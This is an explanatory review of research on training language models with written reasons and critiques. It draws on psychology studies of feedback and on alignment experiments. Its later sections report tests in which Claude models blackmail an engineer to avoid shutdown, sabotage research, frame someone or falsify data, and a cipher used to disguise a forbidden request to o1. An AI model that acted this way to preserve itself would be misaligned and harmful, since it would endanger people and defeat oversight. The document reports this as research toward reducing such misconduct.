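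The number of reasons mattered more. Accuracy on good versus great answers was 71.7% with one reason per pair and 82.2% with up to three. Two annotators may prefer the same letter for different reasons, and a model given both learns more about what can make a letter better.

Reward models that only scored each answer did better than any of these, reaching 94.1% overall. By contrast, full comments beat scores alone in Ye and Benton's story experiment, where a strong model had assessed each story in detail. Hasty or uneven reasons from many annotators may be harder to learn from.

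*HelpSteer3-Preference* used reinforcement learning to train reward models that write their own analysis, rewarding them for matching people's ratings and verdicts. The best of these models scored 84.2% on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, compared with 82.4% for the best conventional one. This training did not use the annotators' written reasons. Some of the gain may come from the starting model, which was already good at reasoning.

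#### Adding the reason to preference training

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, used reasons to train the model that writes the answers. They extended DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs. For prompt x, preferred answer y_w, rejected answer y_l and reason r, they split the probability of seeing both the verdict and the reason:

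p(y_w ≻ y_l, r | x) = p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) · p(r | x, y_w ≻ y_l).

DPO already trains the first factor. For the second, the model reads the prompt, the two answers and the verdict, and learns to write the reason. The loss becomes

L = L_DPO − γ log π(r | x, y_w ≻ y_l),

where γ controls how much the reason counts. The answers therefore improve only indirectly, as when a model learns to predict critiques.

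The researchers mainly trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which also wrote the reasons, and used GPT-4o to judge the results. On the Orca dataset, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 preference pairs to beat the starting model 60% of the time. Training with reasons needed only 3,000 pairs to reach that win rate, which eventually passed 66%. In direct comparisons, the model trained with reasons beat the ordinary DPO model more than 60% of the time.

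Answer length changed even more. On Orca, the average fell from 2,021 with ordinary DPO to 364 with reasons. On UltraFeedback, another dataset, it fell from 2,066 to 1,299. UltraFeedback's preferred answers were longer than its rejected ones, so DPO may have learned that longer is better. That can't explain the long DPO answers on Orca, where preferred answers averaged 784 characters and rejected ones 978.

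Written reasons can evidently counteract a drift toward longer answers, but they may do so by starting a drift toward shorter ones. Just and colleagues noticed that answers became much shorter when the reasons mentioned conciseness. The shorter answers still won comparisons judged by GPT-4o, so they weren't just shortened, but accuracy on trivia questions rose by only 0.8 points with Orca and 1.6 with UltraFeedback.

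General reasons, such as an answer being clearer or more direct, also produced gains sooner than detailed reasons specific to each answer. The researchers think this is because the same general qualities come up in many examples. For the Deeks letters, a model would learn from "clearer and more direct" faster than from "it says when he took over the month-end reports", but the general reason would teach it less about what an employer needs to know.

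They then shuffled the reasons, so that each was attached to a different pair. The model trained on the shuffled reasons won less than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the original ones. A model trained on reasons with their meaning reversed won 10%. The content of the reasons clearly matters, and wrong reasons can make a model much worse. But the shuffled result probably exaggerates how much a model learns from correct reasons, since training a model to write irrelevant text might make it worse at everything.

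### Did the reason cause the verdict?

Written reasons can be useful even if they didn't cause the verdicts. Just and colleagues' reasons couldn't have, because they came from a model that had been told which answer won, but they still improved training. NVIDIA's annotators also explained their choices after making them, so they may have reported what moved them or looked for a respectable justification.

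A gap between annotators' reasons and their verdicts would be easiest to see in matters of style. Annotators mentioned qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness in only 5.9% of the HelpSteer2 reasons, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign that the annotators had focused on substance. HelpSteer3's guidelines let annotators use length only to break ties, generally in favor of the shorter answer. Yet the preferred answers were 8.7% longer in general conversation and 19.4% longer for code. After the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B using a reward model trained on the English comparisons, Llama's answers on one benchmark grew from about 1,800 characters to 6,900.

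Longer answers often contain more useful information, so annotators may have had good reasons to prefer them. A direct test would change only the feature the annotator named. If an annotator says they preferred a Deeks letter because it gives a year, a researcher could delete the year and show the pair to new annotators. If they still prefer that letter, the year probably didn't decide the first verdict.

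#### When annotators disagree

Several annotators can also give confident reasons for a choice that was nearly arbitrary. Agreement between annotators in HelpSteer2-Preference was 0.489 before filtering, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers kept the three most similar verdicts on each pair and dropped pairs where even those were far apart, which raised agreement to 0.843.

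Some of that rise is automatic. Suppose two letters are so evenly matched that each annotator's slight preference is random. Among five annotators, at least three must choose the same letter, so keeping the three most similar verdicts always produces a unanimous verdict. The chance of a unanimous verdict is 62.5% with four annotators and 25% with three. Each unanimous verdict comes with three sincere reasons, and a model trained on them would learn that one letter was better.

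For 22% of pairs, the remaining verdicts roughly canceled out, and the researchers left these pairs out of reward model training. The verdicts alone are of little use for these pairs, but the reasons could be valuable. If one annotator prefers the warmer Deeks letter and another prefers the one with dates, their reasons show that the model should try to write a warm letter that includes dates.

#### Reasons that only repeat the verdict

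A reason can also restate the verdict without explaining it, as in "the first letter is better." Such a reason still fully meets both conditions in a theoretical argument by Just and colleagues, which holds that models need fewer examples if the reasons reveal the verdict and contain little else.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, developed a way to detect such reasons. A common measure of a reason's quality is how much it helps a model predict the correct label, which favors any reason that gives the label away. RORA first uses a small model to find the words that give it away. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible label, and an evaluator learns to predict the label in a way that works equally well across all the versions. The score is the average of

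log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x),

where x is the question, y the label and r the reason. It measures how much the reason helps once the giveaway words have stopped being useful.

They tested this on yes/no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. A good reason gives relevant facts, for example that he is a person and that people can ride horses.

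| Reason | Without RORA's corrections | RORA |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| Relevant facts and the answer | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| Question reworded as a statement | 0.505 | 0.043 |
| Answer only | 0.673 | 0.038 |

Without RORA's corrections, a reason that states the answer scores more than five times as high as one that gives the facts. With them, the reason that gives the facts scores much higher, and adding the answer to it barely changes its score. RORA also ranked reasons written by four language models in the same order as human judges did.

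A similar check would suit HelpSteer3, where annotators must begin every reason with their verdict. It would show whether the rest of the reason supports the verdict, but not whether the annotator reached the verdict for that reason. If two letters are both good, an annotator could write a well-supported case for either.

#### Reasons that merely sound right

People who check the reasons can be misled too. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, studied which qualities predict people's choices between models' step-by-step answers, mostly to math and logic questions. Correctness, completeness and plausibility were among the strongest predictors. The paper defines plausibility as whether an explanation seems believable, true or not.

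When GPT-4o scored the answers, plausibility was the best predictor in both datasets. When three of the researchers scored a sample, plausibility ranked second in one dataset and outside the top five in the other. Correct explanations usually sound plausible too, so the study can't show how often people believe false ones. Its subjects also chose between answers rather than checking annotators' reasons. But a developer who asks reviewers to keep only convincing reasons relies on much the same judgment, and those reviewers could easily keep a fluent reason for a poor choice.

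## What does research on people say about feedback on successful work?

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments comparing people who received feedback with people who didn't. In a few of these experiments, they looked separately at correct answers.

### How much feedback helps

These experiments usually report the benefit as an effect size,

d = (mean score with feedback − mean score without it) / s,

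where s is the standard deviation of the scores. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 607 such comparisons and found an average effect of 0.41. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with feedback did better than about 66% of the people without it. But in more than a third of the comparisons, feedback made performance worse. Sampling error couldn't explain this, and neither could whether the feedback was favorable or unfavorable.

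*Feedback Interventions*, a shorter 1998 article by the same two researchers, traces the belief that feedback almost always helps partly to an influential 1956 review by Ammons. Ammons took people's liking for feedback as evidence that it improves their performance. The review also covered a mechanical device that showed students immediately whether their multiple-choice answers were right. Ammons mentioned that the device usually improved learning, but not that it had made students worse at learning Russian vocabulary.

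Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) published the largest later analysis, *The Power of Feedback Revisited*. Of the 994 effects they collected from 435 education studies with over 61,000 participants, 17% were negative. The average effect size was 0.55, which fell to 0.48 after they removed 35 extreme values. Some of those values came from studies of music as a reward, including one effect of almost 12 that they couldn't reproduce from the published figures.

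They also sorted some of the effects by type of feedback. The last column again assumes a bell curve.

| Type of feedback | Number of effects | Average effect | Share of people without feedback whom the average recipient outperforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 | 59% |
| Correction (right or wrong, with the right answer) | 238 | 0.46 | 68% |
| High-information | 42 | 0.99 | 84% |

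High-information feedback corrected students' answers and helped them monitor their attention, emotions or motivation as they learned. Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that feedback works better the more information it contains. They attribute the large effect to students learning why they made a mistake and how to avoid it.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to write comments instead of giving scores, but explaining a mistake doesn't help a student who didn't make one. The three rows also come from different studies with different students and tasks, and only about a third of the effects could go into the table. Published studies probably overstate the benefit too, since the average effect was 0.49 in journal articles and 0.36 in dissertations.

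More detail can make feedback less effective. *The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) describes an experiment in which students read passages and answered multiple-choice questions. Students who saw only the correct answer did better on a later task than students who also read why the other options were wrong. The experimenters suspected that discussing the wrong options had made those options easier to remember.

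### Four levels of feedback

Hattie and Timperley divide feedback into four levels by what it is about. The last column of the table applies each level to the invented letter for Martin Deeks.

| Level | What the feedback is about | Comment on the Deeks letter |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether the work is right, and what it lacks | "Say which year he took over the month-end reports." |
| Process | How the person did the work | "Before leaving a fact out, work out whether the reader will need it." |
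| Self-regulation | How the person checks and directs their own work | "You know what an employer looks for in a reference. Check your draft for it." |
| Self | The person | "You are a wonderful writer." |

"The Power of Feedback" argues that feedback about the self is the least effective, and that feedback about process and self-regulation best supports deep understanding. Feedback about the task helps when students can use it to improve their methods, but they rarely can. In a 1998 study it cites, students improved only on the questions that had received feedback. In another, students learned to rotate an on-screen "turtle" by typing commands. When they got specific feedback on every attempt, they relied on trial and error and never developed a sense of how far a command would turn the turtle. They used better strategies when the feedback became less frequent.

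Feedback can also be accurate but have little to do with the goal. In an example from Hattie and Timperley, a class is supposed to be learning how to create mood in a story, but the teacher comments on spelling, presentation and how much each student has written. NVIDIA's annotators did something similar when they explained their choice between two good answers mostly by clarity and format.

#### Why praise teaches so little

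Useful feedback, on this account, answers at least one of three questions: what the goal is, how the work compares with it, and what to do next. "You are a wonderful writer" answers none of them. It would fit any letter the reviewer liked, so it doesn't help the writer tell which choices were good and which were lucky. In Luo and colleagues' method, a comment has an effect only if it fits some answers better than others, so generic praise was useless there too.

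On average, praise has had small effects. In figures that Hattie and Timperley take from the 1996 meta-analysis, feedback with praise had an effect of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for feedback without it. A separate analysis of teachers' praise found an effect of 0.12. But these figures don't isolate praise of the person. The 0.09 is for praise about the task, and Hattie and Timperley acknowledge that reviewers often combine praise given as a reward with praise that explains what someone did well. They expect the second kind to work better, though still modestly.

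Kluger and DeNisi offer a different explanation, based on attention. People change their behavior when they notice a gap between their performance and a standard, but they can attend to only a few gaps at a time. Praise and harsh criticism both draw attention to the self, leaving less for the task. This would explain why the effect of feedback was 0.47 when it posed little threat to people's self-esteem and 0.08 when it posed a large one. It would also explain why feedback helped on simple tasks (0.55) but hardly at all on very complex ones (0.03), which need all of a person's attention.

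If praise fails because it contains little information, it should be just as useless to a language model, but if it fails because people start thinking about themselves, the result may not apply to models at all.

#### Is it better to hear about successes or failures?

Kluger and DeNisi write that their 1996 meta-analysis found no evidence of a difference, on average, between information about success and information about failure. Hattie and Timperley cite the same meta-analysis but say that feedback works better when it concerns correct responses, which would favor comments on acceptable work. They give effects of 0.43 for "correct" and 0.25 for "incorrect". Kluger and DeNisi's account is safer to rely on because they did the analysis.

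A bigger problem for comments on good work is that Hattie and Timperley see the main purpose of feedback as reducing the gap between a student's present performance and a goal, and a student who has met the goal has no gap left. Feedback can then confirm the success or help the student set a harder goal. Hattie and Timperley complain that teachers too often answer the question of what to do next with more tasks, so students learn that the answer is always "more". A reviewer with nothing to correct could easily teach a model the same lesson by asking for another paragraph in every acceptable answer.

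### When the answer was already right

Experiments on memory can measure what confirmation is worth, because the experimenter knows which answers were right. Two of them reached opposite conclusions.

For *When Does Feedback Facilitate Learning of Words?*, Pashler, Cepeda and colleagues (2005) recruited 258 people online to learn 20 words of Luganda, a language few Americans know. Everyone saw each word with its English translation twice. Most participants then took two tests, in which they typed the translation and rated their confidence, or ticked a box if they couldn't guess. After each response, one group moved straight on, one looked at a blank screen for five seconds, one saw only "correct" or "incorrect", and one saw the right answer. All of them took a final test a week later.

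Pashler and colleagues found that when people made a mistake, seeing the right answer raised the share they remembered a week later by 494% compared with no feedback. When people were right on the first test, the type of feedback made no significant difference, however confident they had been. The researchers therefore advise designers of teaching software to show the answer after a mistake and to go straight to the next question after a correct response.

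Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2008), in *Correcting a Metacognitive Error*, suspected that this experiment had left out the correct answers that would benefit most from feedback. People who can skip questions tend to withhold answers they are unsure of, including correct ones. So Butler and colleagues required 30 students to answer 40 four-option general-knowledge questions and rate their confidence in each answer. For half of the questions, the students then saw the question again with the correct answer. After playing a computer game for five minutes, they had to recall the answers without seeing any options.

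Students recalled 93% of the answers they had first gotten right when they received feedback, and 79% when they didn't. The gap was widest for correct answers they had called guesses, of which they recalled 85% with feedback and 40% without. Feedback made no difference for answers given with high confidence, because students remembered nearly all of those anyway.

A second experiment, with 30 more students and a delay of two days, gave almost the same overall result (93% and 78%). Feedback also made the students better judges of what they knew. On the final test, they were 83% confident on average in their answers to questions they had received feedback on, and got 82% of them right. Without feedback, they were 56% confident and got 47% right.

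#### Lucky guesses

These results are easier to reconcile if many of the correct guesses were lucky. In the first experiment, students labeled 367 answers as guesses, and 118 of those, or 32%, were right. Choosing at random among four options would give 25%. If each student either knew the answer or picked at random, about 70% of the correct guesses were lucky, and in those cases the feedback gave students new information rather than confirming what they knew.

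The final test fits this reading. After seeing the right answers as feedback, students correctly answered 85% of the questions they had guessed right and 82% of those they had got wrong, so guessing correctly gave them little advantage. Butler and colleagues accept that some correct guesses were luck, but suggest that in other cases a student may half know the answer and need a stronger link between it and the question, or may be torn between two options and need to rule one out.

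The Luganda experiment isn't strong evidence against an effect on uncertain answers, because it produced so few of them. Among correct answers given with very low confidence, people who had seen the right answer later recalled 23%, compared with 4% for people who had moved straight on and 29% for people who had stared at a blank screen. The gain over moving straight on may therefore not have come from the feedback. With standard errors of up to 13 points, though, these figures are too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

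The experiments also differ in their material, the form of the first test and the delay before the last one. Butler and colleagues think the decisive difference was whether people had to answer. This is plausible, but neither experiment varied that factor alone.

Surprise also seems to matter. Fazio (2010) found that people were more likely to remember where feedback had come from after a confident mistake or a correct answer they had doubted. In both cases, the feedback contradicted what they expected. A student who is confident and correct has little reason to spend long on the feedback.

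### Explaining why a step was right

In both memory experiments, feedback on a correct answer could at most show the answer again. A tutor can also explain what made it correct. Mitrovic, Ohlsson and Barrow (2013), in *The effect of positive feedback in a constraint-based intelligent tutoring system*, tried this with SQL-Tutor, a program that teaches students to write database queries. The standard version commented only on errors. The researchers had noticed that expert human tutors also give a lot of positive feedback, and they hypothesized that it works by reducing uncertainty when a student takes a correct step tentatively.

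They proposed that positive feedback should contain three pieces of information: the features of the situation that made the step right, a description of the step in general terms, and the important change that it brought about. For a choice in the Deeks letter, a comment on this pattern might read:

> The manager watched Deeks train two colleagues, which the new employer can't see on a CV. You used the letter for what only the manager could vouch for, so it gives the employer evidence of patience rather than just a claim.

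Students who used the version with positive feedback learned twice as fast as those who used the standard version. Of the studies of human learners here, this one comes closest to testing explanations of good work, because the comments were about steps that were already correct and gave reasons.

The study compared error feedback alone with error feedback plus positive feedback, so it can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the confirmation that came with it. A student who sees only error messages may waste time wondering whether a correct step was a mistake, and a plain tick might have prevented some of that. Faster learning also doesn't show that students learned more or could use the knowledge elsewhere. The study leaves open whether the result applies beyond tasks like database queries, where a program can check the answers to determine when to praise.

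### Comments, grades and kinds of praise

Classroom studies have compared written comments with grades more directly. In Page's 1958 study of 74 classrooms, students who received short written comments did significantly better on a later test than students who received only grades. In a study Ruth Butler published in 1988, students learned more when they received only comments. Grades alone, praise, and comments accompanied by a grade all produced no gain. Hattie and Timperley, who describe both studies, see Butler's result as part of a wider pattern in which feedback about the task becomes less effective when a teacher mixes it with feedback about the person.

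The comments in Ruth Butler's study probably contained the same information with or without a grade beside them, so the information alone can't explain the result. Attention explains it more easily. A student who gets a grade can compare it with everyone else's and may not go on to read the comments.

The kind of praise also matters. In 1998, Mueller and Dweck reported six studies of elementary school children. According to Hattie and Timperley, children praised for their ability came to care more about performing well than about learning. After a later failure, they enjoyed the tasks less and did worse. In other studies, students preferred praise for effort to praise for ability.

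Students can also infer something from praise that the teacher didn't mean. In experiments by Meyer and others around 1980, older students who saw a teacher praise someone's success took it as a sign that the teacher thought the person had little ability. They drew the opposite conclusion when the teacher responded neutrally to success and criticized failure. Younger children took praise at face value.

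Hattie and Timperley cite a meta-analysis in which stickers, prizes and similar rewards reduced people's interest in a task for its own sake, especially if the task was already interesting. Controlling feedback, such as telling students that they had performed as they "should", had an even worse effect.

They also quote an explanation of why some people sabotage their own chances of success. On this account, these people have often received plenty of rewards, but in ways that leave them "deeply uncertain about what the reward was for". Even a real success can be a poor guide to the next task if it is unexplained.

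### Does success make people want criticism?

Some evidence suggests that people who are already good at something get more from criticism than from praise, but it concerns confidence more than skill. Hattie and Timperley describe research from 1988 on people with high self-efficacy, the belief that they can succeed at a task. An initial success helped these people cope with later criticism, and they looked for unfavorable feedback to improve. People with low self-efficacy sometimes avoided the task after an early success, because another attempt could only spoil a good result.

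Criticism can also raise a person's own standard. In a 1989 study, people who received negative feedback became less satisfied with their performance, set higher goals and then did better than people who received positive feedback or none. Hattie and Timperley think this applies when people are committed to the goal. But they also cite research from 2000 and 2001 in which positive feedback motivated people more on tasks they wanted to do, and negative feedback motivated them more on tasks they had to do. These findings are hard to combine into one rule. People are also more likely to return to an activity after positive feedback.

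A reviewer can criticize good work without calling it a failure, for example by passing the letter and then suggesting a question for the manager. Most of these experiments didn't test that kind of comment. Participants were told that they had done well or badly, and those who had done badly had an obvious area to improve.

### What could carry over to language models

None of these studies involved training a language model, so any lesson for models is an inference. That inference is stronger when a result depends on what the feedback contains than when it depends on how the person receiving it feels.

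The finding that confirmation teaches little when the learner is already confident probably carries over. Pashler and colleagues point out that their results fit error-correcting learning rules, in which a system changes according to the difference between its response and the right one. Those rules come from early work on artificial neural networks, so here the comparison with models is more than a metaphor. When a language model trains to reproduce a token to which it already gives probability p, the push on that token's score is proportional to

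1 − p.

The push is 0.01 at a probability of 99% and 0.7 at 30%, which is 70 times as large. Reinforcement learning works similarly. In GRPO, if only one answer in a group of eight passes, it gets seven times the advantage that each passing answer would get if seven passed. In both cases the model learns most from a success it was unlikely to produce, much as students gained most from feedback on correct answers they had doubted.

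This suggests that a developer should focus comments on answers that passed but could easily have failed. If the model writes eight reference letters and only two handle a difficult fact well, those two are like a student's uncertain correct answer, and an explanation could help the model do reliably what it did by chance. An explanation would add less if all eight handled the fact well. The parallel is imperfect, because the formula doesn't distinguish between a token that is improbable because the model is unsure of a fact and one that is improbable merely because the wording is unusual. Training on a surprising but acceptable letter may therefore teach odd phrasing along with good judgment.

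The point about the information in praise should also apply to models. It applies equally to a pass mark, which doesn't show which feature of the answer earned it. This uncertainty may lead people to avoid the next test to protect their self-esteem, while a model may learn to repeat whatever feature happened to accompany the reward, such as length.

People and models may also be similar in who benefits from feedback. Kluger and DeNisi note that the people who need feedback most tend to gain least from it, because feedback helps less on unfamiliar and complex tasks. In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model did worse with detailed feedback than with plain scores. The causes probably differ. A struggling person has too little attention to spare for feedback, while a small model may be unable to work out what a comment implies for its answer.

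#### Findings that depend on being a person

People's self-esteem, enjoyment and wish to look clever explain many of the findings in research on praise. A model in training can't choose whether to persist with a task, and its weights are updated whatever the tone of the comment. So there is little reason to expect that praising a model's ability would make it give up after a failure, as it did with children, or that a controlling phrase would reduce its interest in writing letters.

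The harm from adding a grade to a comment probably doesn't carry over to AI either, if it happens because students look at the grade and ignore the comment. In Ye and Benton's story experiment, the comments still helped when scores were added.

Tone could still matter because language models learn from human writing, in which harsh and gentle comments tend to lead to different kinds of revision. Liang and colleagues found that notes about a user's wish for rigor made Claude models report flaws in sound arguments, which can be explained without any theory of the models' feelings. Although a model has no self-esteem to protect, a developer can't assume that a comment's tone is harmless and would have to test it by training on comments with the same content but different wording.

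Students also differ from models in how they forget. The students forgot material in the five minutes, two days or week between the first test and the last, and much of the value of feedback came from slowing this forgetting. A trained model doesn't forget over time, but it can lose a behavior when later training overwrites it. The equivalent of a delayed test would therefore be a test after further training on something else.

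#### What people bring to a comment

Hattie and Timperley stress that people accept, modify or ignore feedback. A good writer who is told that every job reference must mention punctuality may disagree. Being able to disagree protects people from some bad advice. Training a model on revisions or critiques offers much less protection against mistaken comments. Such comments on acceptable work may therefore do more harm with models than with students, which makes it risky to copy the usual classroom advice to give more feedback.

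People also understand what a comment is for. Someone writing a reference letter might be told to work out whether the reader will need a fact before leaving it out. They could use the same advice when selling a car, because they understand why an employer and a buyer would both care. Even so, students in the 1998 study improved only on the questions they had received feedback about, and Hattie and Timperley recommend moving from comments on the task to comments on the process for that reason. A comment about the process is at least reasonable to try with a model, but the model may learn it as a rule about reference letters, or just as a phrase that reviewers like.

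## Does explaining good behavior produce values that hold in new situations?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained Claude models on examples of good behavior, varied how much reasoning the examples contained, and tested the models in situations unlike the training. The training data contained no comments on the examples, but these experiments come closest to showing whether explaining acceptable behavior teaches values that hold in new situations.

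### Good conduct with and without reasons

In the tests, Claude works as an agent in a fictional organization. It has a goal, tools such as email, and a chance to achieve that goal by doing something unethical. In one scenario, it learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the man carrying out the shutdown is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In the other two, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, the main model in these experiments, misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across the three tests.

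Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude invent tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, then collected responses and used another model to discard any in which the assistant took the unethical option. The remaining transcripts, about 10,000 of them totaling 30 million tokens, were all acceptable by the test's own standard, but fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on them reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts by a preference model's score was even less effective, probably because that model was poor at judging how an agent should behave in such a situation.

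The researchers then changed how the model wrote the responses by adding a passage to the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. The best version described an assistant that thinks carefully about the role of AI agents, admits uncertainty, opposes deception, and argues openly against unfair rules while leaving the final decision to people. The researchers deleted the passage before training and again kept only transcripts without misconduct. Training on the remaining transcripts reduced misconduct to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts.

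Two published excerpts show how the responses differed. In one, written without the added passage, staff emails suggest that an AI assistant for ship repairs sabotage a rival. The assistant mostly analyzes vessel safety and the rival's record, then briefly declines because sabotage would compromise its integrity. In the other, written with the passage, an assistant could alter performance data to survive an unfair comparison. It recognizes this as falsifying records, agrees that the comparison is unfair, and plans to object through the proper channels. Both assistants behave acceptably, but only the second explains much about how to handle a bad rule honestly.

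### Advice about someone else's dilemma

Even a rate of 3% is weak evidence of robust values, because the training dilemmas closely resembled the tests. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In a randomly chosen example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defenses act more freely because attackers are exploiting the wait for human approval, but an automated response once cut power to 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a new threshold for automated action, since the people responsible for the grid should decide that. It asks what caused the earlier failure and suggests automating small, reversible measures while keeping human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service.

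They built the dataset in six steps:

1. They divided the constitution into sections small enough for separate prompts to cover.
2. They generated scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Claude drafted the user's request.
4. Claude reviewed the request and improved it, using guidance from the researchers. For example, the guidance pointed out that real users rarely introduce themselves by name.
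5. Claude wrote a response, with a system prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reviewed the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

The table shows how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved after training on each dataset.

| Training data | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good conduct only | 15% |
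| Test-like dilemmas, good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without step 6 | 19% |
| Advice to users, without step 4 | 2% |
| Advice to users, all six steps | about 1% |

Training on the advice dataset, which had only 3 million tokens, worked as well as training on the set of test-like dilemmas, which was 28 times larger. It also led to better results on an automated audit that looks for many kinds of misbehavior. Training on test-like dilemmas can make the test misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

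### What did the rewriting add?

Without the final rewrite, the advice barely helped. Kutasov and colleagues compare the drafts to the test-like transcripts that showed the right behavior but taught little, so most of the benefit came from improving answers that were probably already acceptable. Claude also changed in more than style, because the tests recorded what it did, and a model that had learned only to sound more principled would still have blackmailed Kyle.

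Which part of the rewriting mattered is less clear. Rewriting could have improved the explanations, the advice, how closely the answers followed the constitution, or all three. As in the 2022 critique loop, the training data contained the rewritten answers but not Claude's reviews of the drafts, so the result doesn't show what a model would learn from the reviews. To isolate the effect of the explanations, researchers could train a second model on the same rewritten answers with the explanations removed and the advice unchanged. They could also have Claude rewrite the drafts without seeing the constitution. In earlier experiments, rewriting without any feedback improved Reddit summaries, so some of the benefit here may have come from a second attempt alone.

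The test-like dilemmas separate reasoning from conduct a little better, since the assistant declined to misbehave in both datasets. But the added passage also changed what the assistant did instead of misbehaving, such as objecting openly. A similar instruction was not enough for the advice data, since the step 5 drafts already had one and still left misconduct at 19%. Kutasov and colleagues expect newer models could combine steps 5 and 6, so the rewrite may have partly made up for Sonnet 4's weak first drafts.

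Sonnet 4 also generated the data for these results. The researchers avoided the larger Opus 4 because it misbehaved more in such dilemmas. Sonnet 4 therefore improved by learning from its own revised answers, which is encouraging for developers who have no stronger model to critique their best one. Self-correction often spoiled good answers when a model had nothing new to check them against. Here the reviewer had a section of the constitution to check them against, which may be why its revisions were much more useful.

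For the Deeks letter, the equivalent training example would be a conversation in which the manager asks whether it is fair to leave out Deeks's lateness. Claude might explain that a reference doesn't have to list every fault, but that an employer whose office opens at seven would have good reason to feel misled. A model trained on such advice might also write better references. The result with Kyle makes this more plausible, because training on advice to other people changed Claude's own behavior. But that result concerned blackmail, which nearly everyone agrees an assistant shouldn't engage in, while reasonable people disagree about the Deeks letter.

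More varied training prompts also helped good behavior carry over to new situations. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary reinforcement learning prompts containing harmful requests. The tools were never useful for the request, but misconduct in the agent tests still fell noticeably faster than with the original prompts. Some apparent failures to understand principles may therefore come from training data that cover too few kinds of situation.

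### The same examples can teach different values

A model can't always infer from good examples what makes them good. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations, in which an assistant expresses cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before fine-tuning, each copy trained on synthetic documents about how the assistant should behave and why, a stage called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. One copy's documents attributed the cheese preferences to a belief that things should be affordable, and the other's to a fondness for American culture.

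The copies then differed on subjects unrelated to cheese. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents alone had a weaker effect than the documents followed by the cheese conversations.

Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of why this works. If A and B are two values that might explain the demonstrations D, then

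P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

When both values explain the cheese preferences equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1. The demonstrations then don't change the odds between A and B, no matter how many cheese conversations the developer adds. The documents change the starting odds. Language models don't literally calculate these odds, but the same ambiguity arises when an annotator prefers a Deeks letter that is both shorter and more specific.

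The experiment also shows that a model can generalize from whatever reason it gets, since nothing about cream cheese makes affordability the right explanation. If a reviewer gives a bad reason for a good answer, the model may apply that reason just as widely. For example, a reviewer might praise the Deeks letter for leaving out his lateness on the grounds that references should never contain anything unfavorable. The letter would be unchanged, but a model that learned this reason might also leave a conviction for theft out of another letter.

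### Learning the standard before the examples

Li and colleagues then applied midtraining to the kind of dilemma in which Claude had blackmailed people. They wrote a specification about how an AI should regard its own replacement. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means, and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on documents about this specification, then on short conversations that followed it. In the tests, the models worked as email agents and came across messages indicating that they might be replaced.

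The main comparison was with deliberative alignment, which OpenAI uses to train reasoning models (*Deliberative alignment*, 2024). A model first receives a request together with the relevant safety policy, and reasons about the policy before it answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy. Reinforcement learning follows, using a reward model that has access to the policies. In one example, a user uses a simple cipher to disguise a request for an untraceable way to pay for a pornographic website. The o1 model decodes the request, considers the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

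OpenAI contrasts this with Constitutional AI, where the principles are used only to produce training labels. It reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o at resisting attempts to get around its rules and at answering harmless requests, and that the training generalized strongly to unfamiliar safety scenarios. But o1 was also a better reasoner than GPT-4o, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the method contributed. Other researchers have a stronger model write the reasoning for a weaker one. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that larger teacher models gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts, so the quality of the training data in this version depends on the teacher.

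Li and colleagues used only the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment for their comparison. The table gives the average rate of misconduct.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either method | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with reasoning (deliberative alignment) | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations worked nearly as well alone. With midtraining, the models also needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach the same rate of misconduct. On Qwen3-32B, though, conversations with reasoning eventually caught up, and with up to 80,000 of them, both methods brought misconduct close to zero. On this test, midtraining mostly reduced the amount of data needed. The researchers would need harder tests to show whether it teaches anything that enough well-reasoned examples can't.

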